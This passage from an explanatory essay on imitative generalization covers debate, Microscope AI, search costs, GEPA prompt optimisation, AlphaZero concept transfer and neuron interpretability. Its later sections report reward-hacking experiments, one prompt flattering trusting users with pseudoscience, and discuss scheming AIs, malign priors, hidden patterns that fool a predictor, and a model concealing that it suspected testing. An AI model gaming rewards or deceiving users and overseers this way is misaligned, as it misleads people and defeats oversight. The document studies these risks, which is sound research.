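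Irving replied that the last step hides the difficulty, because the judge has to say how probable the sentence is given everything else in Z, and nobody can consider everything else. Shah answered that debaters could quote whatever is relevant, as they would from any large external source, and that if this fails here, it should fail for ordinary debates too. Irving disagreed, because people may be able to check debates about some kinds of questions but not others. He had tried and failed to work out what these debates would look like, which he took as some evidence that no suitable procedure exists, or at least that finding one will take work.

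Quoting a few passages at a time can mislead a judge. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die. The table gives a slightly modified version of its example, in which the individual statements are equally probable, and so are the pairs.

| Statements about one roll | Each statement | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

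A judge who sees only single statements and pairs cannot distinguish the two rows, although the statements in the first row cannot all be true together. A dishonest debater could cite the pairs as evidence that all the statements in that row can be true together. Raising n from two to three solves this case, but similar examples exist for every n.

The n-way assumption is therefore false as a general rule, and Irving and Shah disagreed about how much that matters. Shah expected that a sufficiently intelligent AI would eventually find arguments that exploit the cases where the assumption fails, so n might have to increase as AI improves. Irving thought that a fixed safety margin could be enough. For example, computers round their numbers, but for some calculations the rounding error has a proven limit, and no AI, however intelligent, could find an input that exceeds it. Researchers would have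 to know how the assumption fails before they could set such a margin for Z, and nobody has worked that out.

A related problem is that probabilities judged separately may not add up correctly. Suppose Z covers a hundred rival explanations of why a machine broke down, only one of which can be right. Separate debates might give each explanation a cautious-sounding 5%, for a total of 500%. Irving calls one such strategy "lie via normalization": a debater always claims a high probability for whatever is under discussion, and no single debate is large enough to expose the total. To work, imitative generalization would need some way to sample the alternatives, estimate the sum of their probabilities and reduce those that are too high.

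Irving thinks the method could add this to debate. He takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that higher minimum wages make sense only if it doesn't. An AI could recommend stimulus to one person and higher minimum wages to another. If both came up in the same debate, an opponent could expose the contradiction by asking about supply, but nobody would ask if they came up in separate conversations. A method that scores Z as a whole might look for such conflicts across all the conversations the AI could have.

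Evan Hubinger suggested bringing some of this into debate itself by letting a debater cite what the opposing model would have said in answer to another question. That would catch the contradiction about supply. But Hubinger saw a limit in market making, a related proposal in which a model predicts what a person will end up believing. If an inconsistency is too spread out to summarize briefly, nobody can show it to the person, and the same would apply here.

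If people only compare versions of Z, the parts that two versions share would largely cancel out. This makes their task much smaller, though a change can still conflict with a distant passage that nobody is looking at. A rough estimate may also be enough in the many cases where the fit to D settles the choice. Irving's objections show that good judgments about the parts of Z won't necessarily produce a good judgment about the whole, but they leave open whether people can judge a large Z well enough for the method to work.

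In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving described two ways an AI could remain safe if people need simplifying assumptions to understand what a network has learned. The gap between those assumptions and what the AI knows might be smaller than the safety margin. Otherwise, developers would need to elicit the AI's latent knowledge and restrict it to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

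### Extracting the knowledge afterwards

Irving thought Z would probably end up being the weights of the network, with no separate document and with statements produced only when someone asks. Christiano had come to a similar view. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalization might then reduce to an older idea called Microscope AI.

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes that idea as Hubinger understood it from Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inside of neural networks. Developers train a network to make predictions, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and apply that knowledge themselves, never letting the network act in the world. Olah contrasts using Google Translate with having access to all the knowledge of languages it contains.

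Microscope AI trains a network and then extracts its knowledge, while imitative generalization searches directly for something people can use. Barnes sees the two as converging, because both need a human-understandable version of what the network knows, and it is unclear whether every network has one. The two become even more similar if the search starts from a network already trained on D.

A little evidence suggests that extraction can work. Olah's team built the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images that show what the important neurons and layers in several vision networks respond to. Barnes reports that the team learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart. Text conveys that kind of knowledge badly, so the images did help. But the team could rely on human vision and already knew what dogs look like, so its success is only weak evidence that extraction would work for a subject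 like protein folding.

According to Hubinger, Olah is more optimistic than many safety researchers. He thinks people could turn a network into readable code that faithfully reproduces what it does, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He also expects networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks improve to about human level, but beyond that the concepts may become alien to people.

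The order of the steps affects how far people can trust the result. Microscope AI does not train the network to be understandable, but it does not train it to look good to the tools either. Imitative generalization does encourage the model to be understandable, because a Z that people cannot use scores poorly, but the same pressure could also favour notes that merely look plausible. Olah and his co-authors warned of this danger when they proposed training a network using people's views of its internal reasoning, since the network might learn to fool those people.

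Olah thinks that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive with AI systems that act for themselves. Imitative generalization might avoid part of this disadvantage, because its final model answers new questions without anyone consulting Z. Developers would still have to find Z\* first, and that search may take much more effort and compute than training an ordinary network.

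## What the search costs and how it could go wrong

To be competitive, imitative generalization has to be nearly as easy as fitting a network directly to D, but Christiano wrote in *Learning the prior* that it seems harder. Finding Z\* may be harder than fitting the network, and training f to predict what people would say given Z may be harder than training a model to answer questions directly. The search for Z and the training of f also depend on each other, which could cause further problems.

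### Where the extra cost comes from

In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano compared Z to a reference manual and said that developers are in general "completely screwed if that manual is in text". Some entries, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, might be easy to write down. But if a network with a billion weights has learned to simulate how atoms move, the manual would need about a billion numbers to hold the same simulation, and finding them by searching over text is much harder than finding the weights by gradient descent. An image classifier may also have learned that a certain kind of curve is often part of a book, and describing that curve in words would take far more space than the network's own representation of it.

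As a rough calculation, suppose a manual has a million words and each word has 1,000 possible replacements. That allows a billion one-word changes, each of which needs its own score. Gradient descent can adjust a billion weights in one training step, using a few times the computation needed to run the network once. A sensible search would try only a tiny fraction of the possible edits, but it would still start at a large disadvantage to gradient descent. Researchers have begun to measure how learning in text compares with changing weights.

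The difficulty of training f came up again in a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of prizes for new ways to train an honest reporter. The commenter asked whether this difficulty was enough to make imitative generalization fail in the worst case, since matching a person's inference from x and Z might be harder for a model than learning to predict y from x. The commenter offered this as an alternative to the ARC report's counterexample, which concerns the concepts that the best model uses.

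The dog photos show why this might happen. A network trained directly on D only has to learn which pictures show huskies. The model f has to predict what a novice would say about each picture after reading a particular description, and how the answer would change with a different description. It also has to reproduce the novice's confusion between huskies and similar breeds. If people spend an hour consulting Z before they answer, f has to predict their answers in far less time.

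Under ARC's rules, one coherent case of this kind is enough to reject a method. In practice, much depends on what the model can already do. A model that handles language well may need little extra training to follow a description of a dog.

Christiano had raised the same difficulty in 2020 and offered a partial answer. Because f only has to be accurate for versions of Z close to the current one, training it may not be much harder than training a model to predict y directly.

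This answer makes the training of f depend on the search, because f becomes less reliable whenever Z changes and people have to supply new judgments. Suppose the search takes 10,000 steps and people make 100 judgments at each. At five minutes per judgment, they would need about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. Fitting a network to D requires no new judgments, because D already contains the answers. Developers could use larger steps and fewer judgments, but f would then score versions of Z less like the ones it was trained on.

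### Letting people guide the search

Searching over text is difficult, and Christiano's main remedy is to search among the compact codes of a model that imitates people's suggestions for Z. Barnes proposes similar guidance for the dog photos, with labellers suggesting what each breed might look like.

Most random edits to a text produce nonsense, but a model trained on people's suggestions should mostly produce candidates worth scoring. The codes are also numerical, so gradient descent could adjust them.

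The idea that f needs to be accurate only near the current Z is hard to reconcile with guided search, because the best suggestion may be an entirely new hypothesis. In the dog example, there may be no series of small edits from "white pixels in the lower half" to "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" in which every edit improves the score. A search that takes only small steps could therefore get stuck on the first rule. Jumping to the second requires new human judgments before f's score is reliable there.

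Training a model to imitate suggestions is also an open problem once people need amplification to think of good ones. Christiano was fairly optimistic in 2020 because he expected researchers to solve concrete machine-learning problems unless they proved impossible, though he thought one of these problems might make the approach uncompetitive. He later came to think that Z should resemble a network's weights. This would make the search easier, since gradient descent works on weights, but people would find such a Z much harder to use than a book.

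Researchers disagree about how much extra cost is acceptable. Christiano told Filan that a significant conflict between safety and competitiveness really scared him. He said that some other researchers would accept systems that are a little slower or less capable, because they expect people to hold off on deploying dangerous ones. For them, a method that doubled the cost of training might be good enough. But nothing in the argument so far shows that imitative generalization would stay within that limit.

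### How good the answers can be

Even if finding Z\* were easy, the final model would still learn to reproduce what people say when they use it. It may average out their random mistakes, but it would copy the ones they share, so better training would bring its answers only about as close to the truth as theirs.

Christiano describes these answers as "human-level" only in a fairly restrictive sense, because years of practice on D would build skills that people could not fully pass on in notes. Someone who has read a good chess manual will still lose to an experienced player. A network trained directly on D has, in effect, practised on all of it, and Christiano wants the method to do at least as well as that network on questions from the same distribution.

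He hopes that amplification will let people use a richer Z, judge its prior probability better, and make better predictions from it.

Imitative generalization requires slightly more of amplification than question answering does. Amplified people would have to assign sensible probabilities to claims before seeing the data, and keep that step separate from the predictions. Christiano considered this a small addition, because nobody can answer hard questions well without a reasonable prior. But he also said it was not yet known whether amplification would work at all, let alone meet the higher standard.

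Without a search for Z, amplification could not improve the answers enough. Christiano gave Filan the example of the Eiffel Tower's height. People can't work it out by splitting the question into simpler ones, because at some point somebody has to look. A network may have learned the height from its training data through gradient descent without learning how to find it out. Amplification relies on smaller tasks that the model can already do, so it may never recover what the model learned in training. In imitative generalization, the search puts such facts into Z, and amplification helps people use them.

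In a comment on Christiano's post, jon_crescent asked why amplified people shouldn't consult D directly. Christiano replied that they would still need a way to learn from D that was at least as useful as machine learning. The commenter agreed, and added that a Z much smaller than D would have the advantage that developers would have to condense the data only once.

Amplification may still not be enough to match a network. Christiano told Filan in their interview that the manual helps with tasks for which people can state the necessary knowledge as facts, and that networks can represent more than that. If a team of people and AI assistants supplies the judgments, f also has to predict the team's conclusions, which should be harder than predicting one reader's. The objection about the resources f needs may therefore become stronger as amplification improves the answers.

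### A plausible Z that is false

Imitative generalization also optimises Z for what people will believe, so a false Z can score well. The fit to D penalises a falsehood that causes bad predictions on D, but not one that affects predictions only on D′.

Suppose that in all the vault videos in D, tampering with the camera made the picture flicker. In one version of Z, tampering always causes a flicker, while in another, the tampering seen so far did but subtler methods may not. Both can fit D equally well. If people find the first version nine times as plausible, its score is higher by about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, and adding more videos of the same kind doesn't change that. Overseers who believed it could then approve a flicker-free video of a diamond that was no longer there. The search picks the version with the higher score, so this can happen without intent to deceive.

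Debate about the prior may help, since an opponent could point out that nobody has tested subtler tampering. Christiano also argues that the search should favour a version of Z without passages that people would use on D′ but never on D. Such a passage makes Z more complicated without improving its fit, so the model that helps to evaluate the prior has an incentive to bring it up as a reason to mark Z down.

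This would penalize an unrelated paragraph endorsing some future plan. It wouldn't remove the rule about flicker, because that rule improves the predictions on D. The available remedies for this kind of error are more varied data and better human judgment.

Human judgment may be wrong in ways that are hard to correct. People often misjudge how plausible even simple claims are, which is one reason they do experiments. Experiments can correct a poor prior when rival theories predict different results, but people still have to choose between theories that fit the results equally well. Christiano proposed that researchers first study the search as if people had a reasonable prior, and later drop this assumption as they would in other methods that learn from people.

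Dropping it means finding out which of people's judgments are mistakes. Christiano told Filan about a similar difficulty with systems that infer what people want from what they do. No data cleanly separates people's values from their limitations, so the result depends on assumptions about how people go wrong, and he didn't think researchers had good ones. The same seems largely true of the priors people state. AI assistants may correct many individual errors, but there is no known way to detect an error they share with the people they help.

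### Content that no reader notices

A large Z might also influence f in ways that no reader would notice. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner imagined a Z with patterns that look little like human writing but give f extra knowledge about the data. One defence would be to require Z to be hard for another model to tell from human text. Steiner thought this would sharply limit the hidden information but not remove it. A test strict enough to remove it would also keep Z from containing anything beyond human knowledge.

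Christiano replied that Z has to stay readable, because its only purpose is to help people make predictions. If a pattern means nothing to readers, it doesn't change their answers. The model f learns to predict those answers, so the pattern shouldn't affect its predictions either.

The reply is correct for an f that predicts people perfectly. A real f will make mistakes, and a search for high scores could find them, much as researchers find adversarial examples for image classifiers. If people can read all of Z, new judgments should expose the mistake, and developers can retrain f. The search may then find another mistake, so this protection requires more human judgments.

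The outcome is less clear when Z is too large to read. People then rely on AI assistants, which in amplification can be copies of f itself. A pattern that misleads f could also mislead the assistants and so change people's answers. Retraining on those answers would then train f to repeat the mistake. Debate might catch the pattern if one side noticed it and could explain the problem to the judge, but Christiano's reply to Steiner doesn't address this case.

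### Starting from an untrustworthy prior

Some researchers suspect that the implicit prior of ordinary machine learning is malign, meaning that it may favour models containing agents with aims of their own. Another commenter on *Learning the prior*, Chantiel, asked how developers could start from such a prior and learn one they know is safe. An agent that could influence a model's beliefs would have a reason to influence the learned prior too. For example, the learned prior might give reasonable results until a critical moment, then lead the AI to believe it was in a simulation that rewarded misbehaviour.

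Chantiel could think of only two things that might prevent this problem. The learning process might be too weak to hide anything in the new prior, or people might have interpretability tools good enough to verify that the prior is safe. But an agent trying to corrupt the prior would also try to make it look safe to those tools. Nobody answered Chantiel in that discussion.

The danger depends partly on the form of Z. If people write every candidate themselves, an agent hidden in f can affect only which one is selected. If a model writes the candidates, the agent could be in that model and choose what people read. If Z is an annotated network, the agent could be inside Z itself, in a part that people treat as a black box. The form Christiano later preferred, a Z that resembles a network's weights, therefore seems the most exposed to this danger.

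Christiano described something close to an answer in the interview with Filan. Gradient descent may produce an AI that combines useful knowledge with harmful aims, and he would like to use gradient descent to find only the knowledge. He hopes the reference manual will be smaller than a scheming AI, which would need everything in the manual as well as its own schemes. If training tends to find smaller things more easily, it should then find the manual. Christiano said it was very unclear whether this could be done. The size comparison also works badly for text, because much of what a network knows takes up more space in words than in the network's weights. A scheming AI could therefore hold the same knowledge and still be smaller than the manual.

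Christiano thought it fairly likely that developers would need other safeguards too, such as adversarial training. In one version, testers change the activity of individual neurons to simulate situations that they can't find an input for. This makes dangerous behaviour easier to provoke, but it is unclear what situation the altered neurons represent. That makes the results hard to judge, because an action that is harmful in one situation may be reasonable in another. If testers use Z\* to decide which actions are harmful, and an untrustworthy process produced Z\*, their test depends on the beliefs it is supposed to check.

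## Evidence that learned knowledge can be written down and used

Nobody appears to have published a full test of imitative generalization with human overseers. Such a test would need a subject in which a network clearly does better than people, a search that uses people's judgments of Z, and new questions that differ from those in D. Researchers could then check whether people with Z\* answer the new questions better than people without it, and better than a network trained on D. Dog breeds would make a poor subject, since people can already learn to tell them apart. The models would also have to imitate people closely, or researchers couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the method or the imitation.

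Several experiments do test parts of the method, though in most of them a language model takes the overseer's place.

### Learning stored in text

A language model can guide a search over text by reading a record of what went wrong and proposing an edit that addresses it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) developed such a search in *GEPA* and compared it with training a network's weights.

GEPA changes only the prompt, which is the text of instructions that a language model receives with each task. The weights stay fixed. The search starts from a short prompt and repeats four steps until it has used up its budget:

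1. The model attempts a few tasks. A program scores the attempts and, where it can, adds comments such as error messages.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, the program tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.
4. The search picks a prompt from the pool as the next one to improve.

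In one task, the model answers questions that need information from several documents. It searches once, reads a summary of what it found, and writes a second search query. The starting prompt for this second query was one sentence naming the inputs and the output. The final prompt was about a page long and included advice such as searching for the wider region when the question is about that region but the summary gives the population of a small parish.

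Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA about 1,800 to 7,100. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
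|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against several documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
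| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks, though its lead on LiveBench-Math is too small to mean much. Its largest gains were on the two tasks that involve searching documents, where a good strategy can be written on one page. Reinforcement learning did better on the sixth task, competition mathematics. This may be because mathematical skill is harder to convey in notes, but the contest has only 30 problems, so the six-point lead amounts to about two problems.

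GEPA also used most of its attempts to check which prompts were best, and needed only 79 to 737 for learning. However, GRPO's budget of 24,000 attempts is modest for reinforcement learning, and other projects have used hundreds of thousands. GRPO trained only a small set of added weights in the main comparison, but training all the weights gave a similar result.

These results weaken the argument that learning in text must be uncompetitive, but they don't refute it, because the language models that wrote and read the prompts had already learned most of what they knew through gradient descent. A page of advice can be enough for a reader that already has the underlying knowledge. Christiano's manual would have to supply knowledge that its reader lacks, perhaps as much as a billion weights can store, and nobody has tried to find a text like that.

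In a preliminary experiment, GEPA came a little closer to storing specialist knowledge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had to write efficient programs for a new type of AMD chip. On average, its programs used about 4% of the chip's vector-unit capacity, even when it could revise each program up to ten times. With a single prompt from GEPA, they used about 27%. But GEPA's search for a prompt could look up passages in technical manuals when a program failed, so people had already written down at least some of what the prompt contained.

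Agrawal and colleagues also found a partial fix for searches that get stuck. When they always tried to improve the best prompt so far, the search could find one good strategy and then fail to improve on it. GEPA instead keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, unless another prompt makes it redundant. On four of the tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the best prompt. In the dog example, such a search could keep the description of a wolf-like dog even if the white pixel rule had a better total score, as long as the description did best on at least one photo.

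Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2. The Qwen3 8B prompts therefore produced about three quarters of that gain, which suggests that most of their useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the text. A person might be able to use it too, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test that.

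Another of their experiments gives a reason to be cautious about using a language model in place of a person. They reversed the search to find prompts that lowered the score while still stating the task correctly and including everything the model needed. The resulting prompt had remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins between the instructions. GPT-5 Mini's success rate on the competition problems fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because it ended most answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A person would probably have found the remarks odd and ignored them. If Z affected f, the model that predicts people's answers, the way this prompt affected GPT-5 Mini, f's scores would be useless.

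### Whether the text reveals the strategy

High scores do not guarantee that people can see from a prompt what the model has learned to do. In the summer of 2025, researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for work on AI safety, used GEPA to study this. They built three settings with a deliberate flaw in the scoring, so that a model could earn a high score through behaviour that its developers would not want:

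- In a multiple-choice test, half of the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The model earned a reward for following the hint when there was one and for answering correctly when there wasn't.
- Simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. A record of earlier conversations showed whether each user trusted AI advice uncritically. The model earned a reward for agreeing with the trusting users and correcting the sceptical ones.
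- The model built chains of words in which each neighbouring pair forms a phrase, and then had to criticise its own chain. Another model read the criticism while grading, so admitting a weak link could cost points.

The researchers compared prompts from GEPA with models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the same flaws about as often. A large majority of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. This was true in all three settings, but the researchers had deliberately chosen settings where a model can exploit the flaw without reasoning about it in writing, which favours the prompts in this comparison.

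In the setting with trusting and sceptical users, one prompt contained the whole procedure. The model was to search the record for signs that the user consults doctors or lawyers or checks facts. If it found them, it was to explain that the user's suspicion had no basis. If the user followed advice without review, it was to confirm the suspicion and cite hidden surveillance or quantum effects. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they were sorting users this way.

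Because the strategy was written as text, the researchers could also edit it. They had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described the exploit. The flawed score then generally fell, while performance on the intended objective improved. A person could also do this editing, since each search produces only one prompt to read.

The prompts were readable, but in two of the three settings none earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The gap narrowed when the optimizer had example answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, even without that model's written reasoning. This is a simple way to extract knowledge from a trained network, but it can recover only what shows in the network's behaviour on the examples. That is a serious limit if the network's knowledge matters most in situations the examples don't cover.

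One person who read this work noticed that it strongly resembles imitative generalization and knew of no other experiments on the idea. Both methods search for text that helps a reader do well, and people can inspect that text. Neither method searches over the reader's weights.

The MATS experiments had no human prior, however. GEPA selects prompts by reward alone, which corresponds to using only the second term of the objective for Z. The editing step applies human standards after the search has finished, but the editor looks for instructions that the developers don't want, not for claims that are unlikely to be true. The text also consisted of instructions for earning a reward, so nobody had to use it to predict anything about the world.

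Using a model in place of the person causes a subtler problem. A prompt can leave out whatever its reader already does, which for a person is at least human knowledge but for a model may be a habit that nobody knows about. This is a version of Charlie Steiner's worry that f might contain facts that belong in Z. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often left out the criticism of its own work before GEPA had changed anything, so the optimizer didn't have to write the exploit down, and the researchers had to reword the task to make it appear.

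Some prompts also kept part of their effect after editing. In one case, the hint in the multiple-choice test was a fake script that seemed to grade the model against a certain answer. A sentence left in the prompt described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, which made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the setting with trusting users, a leftover list of technical jargon encouraged the model to support the users' beliefs with pseudoscience. The researchers thought a careful person could probably spot such passages. That seems plausible for a page of text, but much less so for a Z that nobody reads in full.

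### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Fewer tests use people as the readers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach top chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any of them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it rated as worse. They then looked for a list of numbers, v, such that v · z⁺ is greater than v · z⁻ at each move, where z⁺ is the network's activity at some point along the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity at the same point along a worse line. Among such lists, they chose one with mostly zeros, to leave out anything irrelevant.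 Other positions in which the same v separates good play from worse play serve as examples of the concept.

Most of the candidates were not useful for teaching. Schut and colleagues tested each one on a student, an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained the student on some examples and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

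The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

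| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and the overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the spread of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than the paper suggests.

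The human part of the study also had no control group. Random positions from AlphaZero's games served as the comparison for the artificial student, but no grandmaster studied such positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may only have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, though they consider this less likely for players who search for such moves all the time. Differences in difficulty between the two tests could also have affected the results, although they assigned the puzzles at random. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

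One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without that weakness.

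Ideas like this are a difficult case for the human prior. One grandmaster called a plan based on the same concept useful but not natural, and it goes against principles that chess players learn early. People would probably have given it a low prior probability, so it could enter Z\* only by improving the predictions on D. In chess, that evidence is easy to get, because a player can follow the moves and see what happens.

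The experiment is still the best evidence that people can learn from a network that surpasses them. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge can be written down, because the grandmasters learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may not capture them fully. Schut and colleagues also kept only concepts that a student could learn from a small set of examples, so we can infer little from the result about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge. Much of it may be further from human ideas, since Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the deeper layers of another strong chess network encoded human concepts less accurately than its early layers.

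According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, researchers found a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) by studying the inside of a model that detects Alzheimer's. People can check a biomarker against patients' records without trusting the model it came from. A test closer to imitative generalization would measure whether doctors who know about the biomarkers make better diagnoses than doctors who don't.

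### Notes on single neurons

An annotated network would need accurate notes on its parts. Single neurons are the obvious parts to annotate, but until recently they seemed unsuitable because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since become far more optimistic. Cammarata's informal 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. By this count, about 90% of the cases in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The shares depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single job, so Cammarata treats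 them as a rough guide.

Cammarata's explanation is that neurons come to respond to more things step by step. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron responded to unrelated things. A short note could still describe the neuron if its writer knew how those things were connected.

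Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John", so a useful note would have to cover the neuron's effect too.

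Facts are usually spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap typically had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. An overseer who wanted to know why a network gave an answer might therefore have to read many notes, though each would make sense.

Researchers can also test a note by using it to make predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) evaluated written descriptions of neurons partly by whether they could be used to detect or simulate the neurons' activity. Imitative generalization scores Z in a similar way, but on predictions about the world rather than the network. They found that most neurons could be described concisely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by the LessWrong user testingthewaters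 (2026), highlights another of their findings, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The post also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

Even perfect notes on neurons would leave the connections between them unexplained. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still regards neurons as mixing several features, and it describes a further problem that would remain if each part had a single meaning. Because a network has to pass all its information through a limited number of channels, strong connections can form between parts that are never active together. These are useless or even harmful to the network's performance.

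That matters for the check on a false note in the dog example, where people reject a network because its snow detector feeds the "husky" neuron. A strong connection like this might be an accident with no effect on any real photo. People would have to observe the network on many photos to find out, and a connection that has no effect on D might still have one on D′.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a second post, comes closest to testing whether the descriptions are useful. Shone and Dunlap used neurons, chosen with the help of their descriptions, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model. The descriptions therefore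 contain usable information, but relying on them instead of training usually reduces accuracy. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, so this too did not test what people can do with the descriptions.

### Turning activity into text

Despite the good results on neurons, large laboratories are putting less effort into describing networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks, partly because present-day safety work, such as monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour, needs interpretability. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). A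 network with a reliable annotation on every part would be the kind of complete account that neither team now treats as its main goal.

Another approach is to translate a network's activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first copy receives the numbers that make up the original model's internal activity at some point in a text and writes a plain-language description. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original.

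The description must contain information about the activity, because the second copy has nothing else to work from. But the training doesn't require the description to be true or even understandable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which an innocent phrase stands for something no human reader would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nonetheless read as plausible interpretations, and that they became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. For example, the descriptions revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from context.

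They also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that could read such descriptions did better than those that could not.

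A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

Anthropic already uses tools that turn activity into text in some of its production monitors, but Lindsey does not think the tools are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. They are becoming more necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

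Such a description covers what the network is doing at one point in one text, so it would be most useful to an overseer as evidence about a single case, such as whether the vault's predictor represents the camera as tampered with. Z would have to contain what the network has learned in general, including how tampering works in situations the network has not yet been given.

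## Why better-informed labels might produce an honest reporter

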